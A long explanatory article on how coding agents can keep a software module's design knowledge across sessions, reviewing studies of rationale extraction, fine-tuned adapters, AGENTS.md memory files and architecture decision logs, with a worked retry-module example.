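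The taxonomy has no component for when to reopen a decision. Constraints come closest, because when a constraint changes, the decisions that depend on it need to be reconsidered. The annotators found no constraints. The supplier's rate limit might count as a constraint or as a need, since the categories overlap. If the Java projects are typical, an agent would have roughly even odds of finding the limit recorded as a need and very little chance of finding it recorded as a constraint.

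These numbers don't measure how much knowledge the projects lost. In many of the 54 commits without recorded alternatives, the developers may never have considered any. Sun and colleagues also left out unusually large commits because these tend to mix several concerns, but developers may well weigh alternatives most carefully in those commits. The study didn't cover mailing lists, chat or meetings either, so a team that keeps its chat logs could have a record of many more of its reasons than this table suggests.

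Reading all this history also takes more tokens than reading the code. The records contained 3,088 sentences, or 49 per commit. At 25 tokens per sentence (another assumption), the discussion of about 650 commits would fill the 800,000 tokens left in the window after the agent has loaded the module. This estimate counts some comments that the agent has already read with the code, but it leaves out the code changes. A module with several years of history will usually have too much to read in full, so the agent has to search.

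### The OkHttp commit

One of the 63 commits shows how scattered the pieces can be. In it, the developers of OkHttp, a library that programs use to communicate over the web, removed code that supported ALPN, a way for a program to tell a server which protocols it can use. The commit message states the goal of dropping ALPN support but gives no reason for it.

A comment at the top of the affected file mentions that Android 4.4 has a concurrency bug. According to two issues, an Android function was not safe to call from several threads (parallel strands of one program), and calling it could crash the application. One of the issues also records the alternatives, including small workarounds to use until a permanent fix in Android was widely available.

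An agent that finds this issue can do almost everything an owner could with the decision. If somebody asks for ALPN support again years later, the agent knows why it was removed, and the remark about a permanent fix suggests first checking whether the devices people still use have a repaired version of Android. An agent that has read only the code and the commit message might put ALPN back, run the tests on a newer device and see nothing wrong.

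Some projects make this easier by putting the reasons in commit messages, as the Linux kernel encourages its contributors to do. In *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025) used 404 messages about the kernel's OOM killer, the component that stops a program when the machine runs out of memory. These messages are usually five or ten sentences long. Of their 2,234 sentences, 774 contained both a decision and the reason for it. In the five Java projects, the average commit message was less than two sentences long. How much an agent can rebuild therefore depends heavily on the habits of the people who worked on the module before it.

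Dhaouadi and colleagues wanted to warn developers when a new change contradicts an earlier decision, which is part of what an owner does when judging a request. Their software pairs each decision with its reason and links the decision to others that resemble or contradict it. They first tried to find reasons by looking for phrases of cause, purpose or manner, but this picked out at most 317 of the 774 sentences. It missed one that proposes removing something to make the code easier to read, because no such phrase introduces the reason, even though a person would easily recognize it. They then used the language model GPT-3.5 to separate decisions from reasons.

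They left out sentences about the state of the system at the time of the change so that the order of events would not bias the analysis. That makes sense for their experiment, but an owner needs those sentences. For example, "The supplier allows two requests a minute" describes a particular time, and the decision to wait 30 seconds depends on it still being true.

### How Argus collects the reasons

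Since the reasons are scattered, Sun and colleagues built a tool called Argus to collect them. It takes one commit and works in three stages:

- It gathers the commit message, the code comments and the linked issues, pull requests and reviews, and splits them into sentences.
- A language model labels each sentence as expressing a goal, a need, an alternative or none of these. The prompt includes the code change, definitions of the labels and two worked examples with explanations. Argus runs this stage three times and keeps the majority verdict.
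- The model writes a short summary of each component from the sentences with that label.

Sun and colleagues separated labelling from writing partly because a model may lose focus when it must process all the material in one long prompt. They developed the prompts on 13 of the commits and tested Argus on the other 50, using OpenAI's o4-mini.

In the labelling stage, Argus found 164 of the 176 labels that the human annotators had assigned, a recall of 93.2%. It also added 155 labels that they had not assigned, so only 51.4% of its labels were correct (its precision). An agent relying on Argus would therefore seldom miss a recorded reason, but nearly half of what it received would not be a reason for the change.

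The average hides large differences between the components. Argus did well on goals, which the commit message usually gives anyway. For the other two, its precision was much lower:

| Component | Labels Argus assigned | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 137 | 105 | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| Need | 130 | 51 | 39.2% | 91.1% |
| Alternatives | 52 | 8 | 15.4% | 80.0% |

When Argus labels a sentence as a rejected alternative, the label is wrong more than five times out of six. This is partly because only ten of the 2,280 sentences in the test were rejected alternatives. A tool that wrongly flags 2% of the other sentences will produce about 45 false alarms, which is roughly what happened.

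Some of the errors would do more harm than others. In one Spring Boot issue, a developer wrote that "another option" would be to keep a setting and add a note to the documentation. Argus labelled this a rejected alternative, but it was the option the developers chose. An agent that trusted the label would believe the team had rejected the design it currently uses.

Argus made another error on the same OkHttp issue that explains the ALPN decision. It counted a suggested workaround as an alternative, although a follow-up comment points out that the application already had that workaround, so it had nothing to do with the problem. In another case, Argus missed a reason that emerged only from two sentences together, even though the prompt told the model not to judge sentences in isolation. Both times it failed to connect neighbouring remarks, and a larger context window wouldn't prevent that.

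Newer models did not solve the problem either. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 had the same overall recall and lower precision, and Gemini 3 Flash had much lower precision. Adapting the prompt to each model helped, but only brought GPT-5.2 to about the level of o4-mini. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that is better at reasoning may read reasons into sentences that don't contain any. These models' successors may behave differently, but a more capable model isn't necessarily more careful about what the records support.

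### Recovering a reason and inventing one

Errors in labelling carry over into the summaries. Argus described rejected alternatives for nine commits whose records contained none, while only five commits in the test set had any. It also described a need for the change in nine commits that had none recorded. Usually it had taken a real sentence about some other problem and presented it as the reason for the change.

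Human readers may not notice when a summary gives a plausible but wrong reason for a change. Sun and colleagues showed summaries to 12 Java programmers, who agreed in 29 of 35 ratings that the summary helped them understand the reasons for the change. The programmers saw the commit message, the code change and the summary, but not the issues and discussions behind the change. They could judge whether a reason was plausible and fitted the code, and one complained that a summary didn't match, but they couldn't tell whether a plausible reason was the real one.

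If there is no record of the supplier's limit, a model asked why the retry module waits 30 seconds might answer that the wait avoids overloading the supplier, which is close to the truth. It might just as easily answer that the wait gives a brief network fault time to clear. Both explanations are sensible, but an agent relying on the second could cut the wait to five seconds on a reliable network, and the supplier would start rejecting orders.

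To recover the reason for a decision, the agent has to find something that a person or an earlier instance recorded about it. Inventing a reason takes only general knowledge of why programmers do such things. Recovered and invented reasons look the same in an answer, so the agent needs to show its source. Three of the programmers in the study asked for a link from each summary to the material behind it, and Argus already stores these links internally. An owner that can't provide a link should say that the reason is unknown and that its explanation is a guess. If it writes the guess into a comment as fact, the next instance will find what looks like a recorded reason.

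Links don't help with a rejected alternative that left no trace. A developer might have spent a week on parallel retries for the retry module, seen the cancellations overtake the orders, and deleted the work without committing it. The code, commits and issues would then be the same as if nobody had ever thought of parallel retries. An agent couldn't tell from them which had happened, whatever method it used to read them and however good its model.

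The agent can still work out the problem afresh. It might reason that parallel requests can arrive in a different order and check whether the order matters to the supplier. That would give it the most important warning, though it still wouldn't know that somebody had already tried parallel retries. But it has to repeat this work, perhaps in every session, and it has to suspect a problem before it will look for one. If the fault appears only when a cancellation follows its order within a few seconds, an ordinary test will pass and the agent will conclude that parallel retries are safe.

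### Could training put the module into the weights?

Goedecke hopes for agents that change their own weights. This suggests training the model on the module, instead of having it reread the code and history, so that it starts each session already knowing the module.

The training works much as it did when the developers built the model. A program shows the model pieces of the code, the commit history and the discussions, has it predict the text, and adjusts the weights to make its predictions more accurate. Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so engineers often leave them unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the adapter adds a correction to some of the model's large tables of numbers, and each correction is the product of two narrow tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns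 has about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 16 to that table needs only 131,072, less than 1% as many. The team can store the adapter as a small file and load it together with the model.

Unlike rereading, training on hundreds of past changes to the module, together with what went wrong, might give the model some of the suspicion that an experienced owner can't put into notes. It is uncertain whether a single module's history would be enough, because it offers few examples of each kind of failure.

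A fair test would separate what the model learned in training from what it can read during the test. Härtel's experiment included a suitable control. The model receives only the name of an item, such as a commit, and has to classify it without seeing the contents, so a correct answer suggests that it memorised something in training. The questions for a module owner should cover the reasons for decisions and the rejected alternatives as well as the names of functions, and some should be about events that never happened. Otherwise a trained model that had only learned to sound like the project's developers could get a high score.

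Even successful training couldn't supply a reason that is missing from the material. It also makes known reasons harder to check, because the weights don't record which issue or commit a reason came from. The module also keeps changing. When the supplier raises its limit, an engineer can correct a file in seconds, but a trained model has to learn the new number and stop giving the old one.

The next model change then makes the adapter useless, because an adapter contains corrections to one particular set of weights and a new model has different weights, often in tables of different sizes. The team has to train another adapter from the original material, so it must keep that material anyway. Often it can't train one without the vendor's help, because customers can't download the weights of closed models, and TecAdmin notes that the leading models released in November 2026 are all closed. Anthropic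 guarantees Fable 5.2 only until November 2027. A module that lasts ten years might need ten rounds of training, each followed by a check that the new model can still give the reason for the 30-second wait.

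## Do memory files help later sessions?

Unlike an adapter, a memory file still works after a new model replaces the old one. The harness also loads it in every session, so the agent doesn't have to think of searching for it. But somebody must choose what goes into the file, because it has to stay fairly short.

### How does a memory file work?

Many agents read a file called AGENTS.md, while Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md. A developer writes the file by hand or runs a command that has the agent inspect the repository and draft it. The team keeps the file in the repository. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 repositories with an AGENTS.md.

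When a session starts, the harness looks for files with names it recognises and copies their text into the context window. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents and found that the details vary. Codex joins every AGENTS.md from the project's top folder down to the folder where the agent is working, with the most local instructions last. Mistral Vibe and OpenCode also load a subfolder's file when the agent first reads something in that folder. The retry module could therefore have its own file, which would take up no space in sessions that never touch it.

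A memory file reaches the model as text in its prompt, and the model may not follow it. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents nine small tasks that each depended on one written rule. With Claude Code, the agents followed three of the rules in all four runs when the file was called CLAUDE.md, and in none when the same text was called AGENTS.md, because Claude Code ignores files with that name. A team that switches from Codex to Claude Code could therefore lose the use of its notes, though importing AGENTS.md into CLAUDE.md should prevent this. In another of the nine tasks, no agent followed a rule that the file marked as having the highest priority.

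If no person or agent revises a line in the memory file, it can go out of date while every session keeps loading it. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories, found that developers had revised 67% of the Claude Code files over several commits, mostly in short bursts.

### Who writes the memory, and who checks it?

Several agents now write their own memories in addition to the files people write. Barbaste and colleagues found that the agents differ most in who writes these memories and who reviews them.

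| Agent | Who writes the memory | Who reviews it before later sessions use it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A background agent, from the records of recent sessions | No person |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | The model, by editing files directly, and a background agent that proposes additions from finished sessions | The user, for the background agent's proposals |
| Claude Code | People write CLAUDE.md, and the model writes notes in a separate folder for each project | No separate review step |
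| OpenHands | The model, in AGENTS.md itself | No separate review step |
| Hermes | The model, in two files of at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters | No person, but software scans for malicious instructions |
| Pi and Mini-SWE-Agent | Nobody | There is nothing to review |

Codex creates memories in two stages. A language model first extracts possible memories from each recent session and removes passwords and other secrets. A second agent, without network access, then merges them into a folder of files and checks the differences from the previous version. Codex adds these memories to new sessions and keeps track of which ones it uses.

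Gemini CLI's background agent also reads finished sessions, but it puts its proposed changes in an inbox, and they take effect only if the user accepts them. None of the other ten agents has a step like this. The model can also edit GEMINI.md or a private notes file with its normal editing tools, without going through the inbox. In the default mode the user has to approve each of these edits, but other modes apply them automatically.

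*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) makes a similar comparison of 13 open-source agents but leaves out Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it without readable source code. Barbaste and colleagues used a circulating copy of its source, so their description may not match the current product.

Human review works only if the reviewer can tell whether a note is true. If the agent is the module's only owner, perhaps nobody remembers the supplier's limit, and the user will probably accept a note that attributes the 30-second wait to network faults. OpenHands writes its notes into a file that the team shares, so a colleague may notice a mistake while reviewing the code, but only if they know enough to recognize it.

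### Which kinds of owner knowledge do the files hold?

Most files tell an agent how to work on the project. *Agent READMEs* found that build and test commands, implementation details and architecture were the most common content. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites another survey that found architecture sections in 72.6% of 328 Claude Code files. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025) reports that half of the CLAUDE.md files it examined had a system overview and 15.4% defined the agent's role in the project. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that coding conventions and contribution guidelines were also common in AGENTS.md files, while sections on troubleshooting and security were rare.

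These files mostly describe what the code does, which is the first of the five kinds of owner knowledge. A careful reader could also learn this from the code. The conventions help a little with judging new requests because they describe what a good change looks like in that project, but they don't help an agent decide whether to make the change.

None of these surveys lists reasons, rejected alternatives or conditions for reopening a decision among the common topics. The files may still contain them, because an architecture section can include a reason that a survey sorting sections by topic wouldn't count. Some files also contain prohibitions, such as "never retry orders in parallel". That line protects the module from the old mistake, but without the reason an agent can't tell whether it also forbids splitting the failed orders between two servers.

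### The ETH Zurich evaluation

The most thorough test of these files is *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. The projects in older benchmarks had no such files, so the researchers built a new benchmark, CTXBENCH, from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had committed a context file (their term for a memory file like AGENTS.md). From 5,694 pull requests, they kept 138 that fixed a bug or added a feature.

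Many of these pull requests had poor descriptions and no tests, so a language model wrote a detailed task description and a set of tests for each one, using the developers' change as a guide. The researchers inspected them all and loosened the tests for 25 tasks. They also used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark drawn from 11 popular Python projects that have no context files.

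Four agents each attempted every task once without a context file, once with a file that the agent's own command had generated and, on CTXBENCH only, once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if all the tests passed. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and the last row gives the simple means of the four agents.

| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, generated file | CTXBENCH, developers' file |
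|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones changed the success rate significantly. The rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with no file, but a difference at least that large would turn up about 21% of the time even if the files had no effect. The rate was also about four points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones, and this difference was significant (p = 0.038).

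Generated files also raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. Reading the files accounts for little of this, because the developers' files averaged only 641 words and longer files did not clearly raise the cost more. The cost rose mainly because the agents followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more files.

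The extra testing apparently didn't lead to more correct changes. Similarly, in an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Rombaut cites, prompting agents to write more or fewer tests changed their success rate by at most 2.6 points.

Overviews of the code were no more useful. Agents didn't reach the relevant code in noticeably fewer steps, although eight of the 12 developers' files had an overview, as did nearly all the files generated by three of the four models. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the context file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, when the text was already in its context.

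Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeat a project's other documentation. To check, they deleted that documentation and ran three of the agents again. Generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file can therefore help in a project with no documentation, but it adds little for a later owner, because another instance can find the same information where the first agent found it.

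Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now, and limiting handwritten ones to instructions that agents need and the README doesn't already contain. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) objects that their evaluation does not isolate which features of a file do harm. They did remove the testing, tools and overview sections from generated files, one at a time. This made no significant difference to success, but removing the testing section lowered the cost on both benchmarks.

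### A smaller test with newer agents

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two more recent combinations of agent and model, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Codex attempted 17 tasks from three Python projects, and Claude Code attempted 15 of them. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: with no context file, with the whole AGENTS.md in its prompt, and with a hint to consult a folder of reference pages. This gave 288 scored runs.

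Codex passed 58.8% of its runs with no file, 56.9% with AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the reference pages. Claude Code passed 53.3% with no file and 55.6% in each of the other two conditions. None of these differences was significant, but the experiment was too small to detect subtle ones. Khatri estimates that it would have missed a true difference of 30 points almost half the time, and that reliably detecting a difference of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. The experiment adds a little support to the ETH result but couldn't establish it alone.

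Khatri also examined four tasks that agents narrowly failed, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one, the agent wrote a whole optimisation step for a compiler but introduced a bug.

Another of the four is harder to classify. The task was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent instead wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, and the project's real AGENTS.md didn't prevent it. But an owner who knew that the project renews its tokens in advance could have written that down in one line. The experiment doesn't show whether such a line would have helped, because Khatri used the existing files unchanged.

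One line in a real file did change how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with AGENTS.md in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the reference page. The average attempt took 2,689 seconds without the file and just over 2,000 with either form of it. These results come from only a handful of tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards, but it is plausible because the agent would otherwise be slow to discover how long the tests take.

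### Why did Lulla and colleagues find faster runs?

Lulla and colleagues got a more encouraging result in January 2026. They gave Codex 124 small tasks from 10 repositories, each based on a real pull request of at most 100 changed lines, and compared runs with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output fell 16.6%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens.

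This doesn't contradict the ETH finding on success, because Lulla and colleagues didn't score whether the changes were correct. They looked at 50 of the outputs to make sure the agent had made a real attempt. An agent can finish sooner because it knows where to look or because it checks less. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded, also warns in its guide to AGENTS.md that these figures are not evidence that the file produces better code.

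The two studies seem to disagree about effort. Lulla and colleagues suggest that a file describing the project's structure saves the agent some exploration, but Gloaguen and colleagues measured exploration and found more of it when agents had such files. The choice of agent can't be the whole explanation, because both studies ran Codex with closely related models. In the ETH evaluation, Codex with GPT-5.2 cost more and took slightly more steps when it had the developers' files.

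Other differences between the studies probably matter more:

- Lulla and colleagues selected their files. They kept only repositories whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project, which left 26 of 89. Gloaguen and colleagues took whatever file the developers had committed.
- Their tasks were smaller. The average change in CTXBENCH was 119 lines, and the largest was nearly 2,000.
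- They counted different things. The savings that Lulla and colleagues found were in time and output. The median number of tokens overall, which includes everything the agent reads, rose by about 1%, so their study doesn't show that the typical task became cheaper.

Khatri instead suggests that studies with different agents see different effects because a task can be very easy for one agent and borderline for another. That could explain a disagreement about success, but Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success.

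The instructions in the files may explain much of the rest. Instructions to test thoroughly make an agent slower, while a warning about a slow set of tests makes it faster. The files in the three studies contained different instructions, so there may be no general answer to whether a memory file saves work.

### What if the memory holds earlier work?

Zhang and colleagues had better results with a different kind of content. Their system, Memorix, stores every version of a project's rules, documents and records of past work. An agent selects the material that suits a project, and Memorix puts it in a folder, where later sessions read it as ordinary files. When a source changes, Memorix marks the selection as out of date, and the user decides whether to update it.

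The test of Memorix used 99 tasks from 12 projects, with records of 300 earlier tasks as the memory. The agent solved 44.4% of the tasks without memory and 64.6% with Memorix. With three other systems, which searched the same records from scratch for each task, it solved between 50.5% and 59.6%. Preparing the Memorix folders cost $1.66 for the whole experiment.

A gain of 20 points is far larger than anything in the ETH evaluation, probably because the records showed how an agent had dealt with earlier problems, which the code alone doesn't show. But the people who built the system ran the test, and the benchmark's makers chose the 99 tasks because their issues or pull requests were linked to the earlier ones, which makes the memory unusually relevant. The gain also varied widely by project, with success rising from 19.2% to 57.7% in SymPy but staying at 75% in Matplotlib.

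The same work shows that the wrong notes can be worse than none. When the task was to complete code for a particular version of the Torch library, a model passed 71.1% of the tests without documents, 75.6% with documents for the right version and 37.8% with documents for other versions. Memorix avoids this by matching the documents to the version in use. Its warning about outdated material would help the owner of the retry module only if the supplier's terms were among the stored files and somebody saved the new terms when the supplier changed its limit.

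### What do these tests show about owning a module?

Most of these experiments score each task by running tests on the finished code. Tests can show that the new behaviour works and that the old behaviour they cover still does, but they can't show that the agent respected a decision whose reason no test encodes. If an agent brings back parallel retries and the tests send only one order at a time, it passes, and a memory file that would have prevented the mistake gets no credit. (If the team had written a test for the order of cancellations, it would have caught the mistake without any memory file.)

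The tasks in CTXBENCH also don't test most of an owner's judgement. Each task comes from a pull request that passed the project's own review, so the right response is always to make the change, whereas an owner sometimes has to decline or suggest something else. Each task also starts from a separate snapshot of the project, so an agent never has to work with code it changed in an earlier task.

The detailed task descriptions may hide some of the value of background knowledge too. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench tasks in the same way, GPT-5.2 solved 70.8% of them without a context file, up from 57.0% with the original descriptions. The detailed descriptions helped much more than any context file. But the model that wrote them had seen the finished change. In ordinary work, someone who knows the module has to turn "make retries faster" into a precise request, and that person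 is often the owner.

None of this proves that owner knowledge would have helped, and the results also support a more sceptical reading. The tasks were real changes to real projects, and the agents made most of the changes on CTXBENCH correctly without a file. For those tasks, the researchers had also removed the project's history. Apparently the code, the remaining documentation and a clear request are enough for a large share of maintenance. Perhaps the old reasons rarely matter, and long-serving owners overestimate how often they do because they remember the times when knowing them helped.

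That reading is plausible for routine fixes. The tests can't show how much is lost in other cases, partly because the effect may be too small to detect. If a memory file prevented one bad decision in every 50 changes, the success rate would rise by two percentage points, which is close to the non-significant gain from the developers' files. In a module with 300 changes a year, that would prevent six bad decisions, one of which could be to bring back parallel retries.

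A fairer test of ownership would use requests that conflict with an old decision, and compare the usual kind of file with one that records the decision and its reason. The agents' readiness to follow instructions suggests that the recorded decision would influence them, but they might keep following it after the reason no longer applies. An agent that reads "Retry one order at a time, because cancellations have overtaken their orders" can check whether that can still happen, which it couldn't do if the file only said "never retry in parallel". Including the reason adds only a few words, but if a module has hundreds of past decisions, they can't all fit in a file of ordinary length.

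## Do design logs keep the reasons?

A team can record past decisions, with their dates and reasons, in a design log instead of the memory file. The agent can open the log when it needs it, so the log can be much longer than the memory file. People proposed such logs decades before coding agents existed, but mostly failed to maintain them.

### Issues, options and decision records

The design theorist Horst Rittel was the first to argue that designers should systematically document their reasons as part of designing. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) describes the issue-based information system (IBIS), which Rittel and Kunz published in 1970. Designers write down each disputed question as an issue, the proposed answers as positions, and the points for and against each position as arguments. In the retry module, the issue "How should we resend failed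 orders?" would have the positions "one at a time" and "in parallel", with the ordering fault as an argument against "in parallel". The rejected design stays on file as one of the positions.

McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, noticed that IBIS can't show that the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another, and that it leaves out questions nobody disputes. For example, a kitchen's design depends on the size of the family, even though nobody debates that size. The supplier's rate limit is a similar case. McCall's version, PHI, includes undisputed questions and links each question to those it influences. An owner could follow these links from a new rate limit to the decisions that need another look.

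*Questions, Options, and Criteria*, by MacLean, Young and colleagues, presents a related method, design space analysis. Designers list the questions, the possible options and the criteria for comparing those options. For the retry module, the criteria might be speed, staying within the supplier's limit and keeping orders in sequence. Designers construct the analysis alongside the product, and MacLean and his co-authors stress that it is not a record of the design process. It could therefore include an option nobody considered at the time, or a good argument that played no part in the choice.

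Software teams now mostly use something simpler, the architecture decision record (ADR). Michael Nygard proposed it in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). According to *Architecture Decision Record*, he coined the term but did not originate the decision log. Nygard worried that newcomers who don't know the reason for an old decision can only accept or change it blindly, and that a team that blindly accepts too many decisions becomes afraid to change anything.

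An ADR covers one significant decision in a page or two. It has a title, the context (the facts and pressures at the time), the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. The team keeps the records with the code. If the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Nygard had used the format for only a few months when he wrote about it. His evidence was that six to ten developers who joined projects with ADRs all said they appreciated the context.

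### A decision record for the retry module

Here is a short ADR for the retry module, in Nygard's format:

| Line of the record | Owner knowledge it carries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Title: "ADR 7: One retry at a time, 30 seconds apart" | What the module does | The reasons |
| Context: "The supplier accepts two requests a minute and rejects the rest." | Why the module waits | Where the figure comes from, and when somebody last checked it |
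| Context: "We built a parallel version. Cancellations reached the supplier before the orders they cancelled, so we dropped it." | What people tried and rejected | Which other designs would have the same fault |
| Decision: "We will wait 30 seconds after a failure and retry one order at a time." | What the module does | That the wait and the sequence have separate reasons |
| Status: "Accepted, 12 May 2024." | None of the five kinds, only that the decision stands | When to reopen it |
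| Consequences: "A hundred failed orders take about 50 minutes to clear." | A fact that helps in judging new requests | How much delay the shop can accept |

This is far more than the code reveals. But the format has no heading for rejected alternatives, so a hurried writer could omit the parallel version and still fill in every part. Nor does it have one for when to reopen the decision. Nygard expected this to be clear from changes in the project's context, but somebody has to notice that the supplier's terms have changed.

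*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that a record of an institutional decision should answer, and two would help here: what must stay true for the decision to hold, and what does the decision not establish? The answers might be "Reopen the wait if the supplier changes its limit" and "This record does not rule out a shorter wait". With those two lines, the record contains four of the five kinds of owner knowledge and some of the fifth. The rest of the fifth is judgment, such as recognising the old ordering fault in a request to split the failed orders between two servers.

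### Why people stopped writing

Between 1970 and 1980, the United Nations, the West German parliament and several other public bodies tried IBIS. None of these projects got past the pilot stage, and each was judged to have somehow failed to serve the design work it was meant for. Fischer and his co-authors later built software for PHI, and a physician used it to write the equivalent of 500 pages on health care policy in 11 weeks. The record was what he wanted to produce, but many people who were designing something else didn't want to use PHI because the effort outweighed the immediate benefit.

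The records also tended to stop once the students began to draw. In 1985, two classes of about 20 students recorded their reasons while designing a shopping centre. This worked until they started drawing the buildings, after which it was practically impossible to get them to write anything down. In another class, two students documented the work of a group of five. They produced 175 pages, but their record also stopped shortly after the drawing began. A software log with this weakness would contain a lot about requirements and little about problems discovered while coding, such as cancellations that arrive before their orders.

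Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, argues that software for groups tends to fail when the people who do the extra work are not the ones who benefit. An automatic meeting scheduler, for example, benefits the manager who calls the meeting, but it works only if everyone else keeps an electronic calendar. Design logs have the same problem. A developer who drops parallel retries might spend half an hour writing a record that saves somebody else a week two years later.

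Designers also get no feedback on what they record, and Horner and Atwood point out in *Design Rationale* that they often can't tell whether it will ever be useful. Recording interrupts them when they most need to concentrate, many decisions happen in informal conversation, and some of the knowledge is tacit. Horner and Atwood ask why far more papers describe systems for design rationale than describe successes.

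### What changes when an agent writes the log?

An agent can write a page in seconds, so it is no longer much of a deterrent that the instance writing it won't be there to benefit. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a focus group held in July 2026 with 22 practitioners and academics. Documenting decisions, particularly in architecture decision records, was among the participants' most common and least controversial uses of AI. They also used the records as the agents' memory between sessions.

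So an agent largely removes the extra effort that put people off PHI, but it doesn't ensure that the log contains real reasons, especially if the agent writes the log afterwards. In *AgenticAKM* (Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma, 2026), agents produced ADRs from existing code. One agent summarised the repository, another drafted the records, and two more checked the summary and the drafts, returning them for revision up to three times. Thirteen people rated these records and others produced from a single prompt, for 29 repositories that they knew well or had worked on, without knowing which method had produced which. The agents' records averaged 3.8 or 3.9 out of 5 for overall quality, depending on the model, against 3.3 for the single-prompt records.

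The raters scored relevance, coherence, completeness and conciseness, but nobody checked whether the stated reasons were the original ones. One participant praised the agents' records for reflecting "actual architectural reasoning", but an invented reason can give the same impression. An agent needs to write the record while the failed test or the supplier's reply is still in its context, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct the reasons later.

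### How PROJECTMEM keeps its log

Malo and Qiu (2026), in *PROJECTMEM*, describe a system that asks agents to do this. It stores a project's history as a text file with one event per line, and the software only ever adds lines. There are five types of event:

- An issue opens a problem.
- An attempt records something the agent or developer tried, and whether it worked, partly worked or failed.
- A fix closes the issue.
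- A decision records a choice about the design or the product.
- A note holds any other lasting detail, such as a quirk of the setup.

After every new event, a program that uses fixed rules and no language model rebuilds a summary for the agent to read at the start of a session. The summary lists every issue with its fix and the three most recent attempts that failed or only partly worked, every decision that still stands, the ten latest notes and up to 20 important files. If the summary is damaged, the program can rebuild it from the log.

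Because the software never edits old lines, a decision that replaces an old one has to give the old one's identifier in a field called "supersedes". The summary lists only the decisions that no other event has superseded. If decision B replaces A, and C later replaces B, the summary shows only C. A stays out of the summary even if C means "go back to A", so whoever writes C has to repeat A's content and reasons.

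The summary omits retired decisions, although they remain in the log and appear in searches with a label. This keeps the agent from seeing contradictory instructions, but it can also hide what people tried and rejected. If the retry team had recorded parallel retries as a decision and later replaced it, a new instance reading the summary would see only the sequential design. The summary would include the failure only if somebody had also logged it as a failed attempt.

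PROJECTMEM has another safeguard, a check that the agent should run before editing a file. It lists only the failed attempts on that file from the last 30 days, so it would leave out the parallel version that failed two years earlier. The check also wouldn't help if the agent put its new parallel code in a different file, because it doesn't examine the code the agent is about to write.

A decision event also has no field for the reason, so the log records the reason only if the writer includes it in the text. In an example from Malo and Qiu, an invented payments service moves some of its data from one database to another. The new decision names both databases but doesn't explain the move. An ADR at least has a context section, which looks wrong if left empty.

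### What did PROJECTMEM's evaluation establish?

Malo and Qiu used the system in their work for six months and collected 3,228 events from 27 projects. The logs contained 529 issues, 427 of which ended with a recorded fix. Of those 427, 86 had at least one failed attempt logged before the fix. These are the cases where the system might later have a failed attempt to warn about. Malo and Qiu didn't record how often the check gave a warning or whether a warning changed what an agent did, and they say they have not shown that the system prevents repeated failures. Their projects may also be unusual, and one of them supplied 42% of the events.

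The evaluation did show that the check can be fast. On an artificial project with 1,500 events, an improved version took 79 milliseconds, compared with 42 seconds for the previous version. At that speed, an agent can run the check before every edit.

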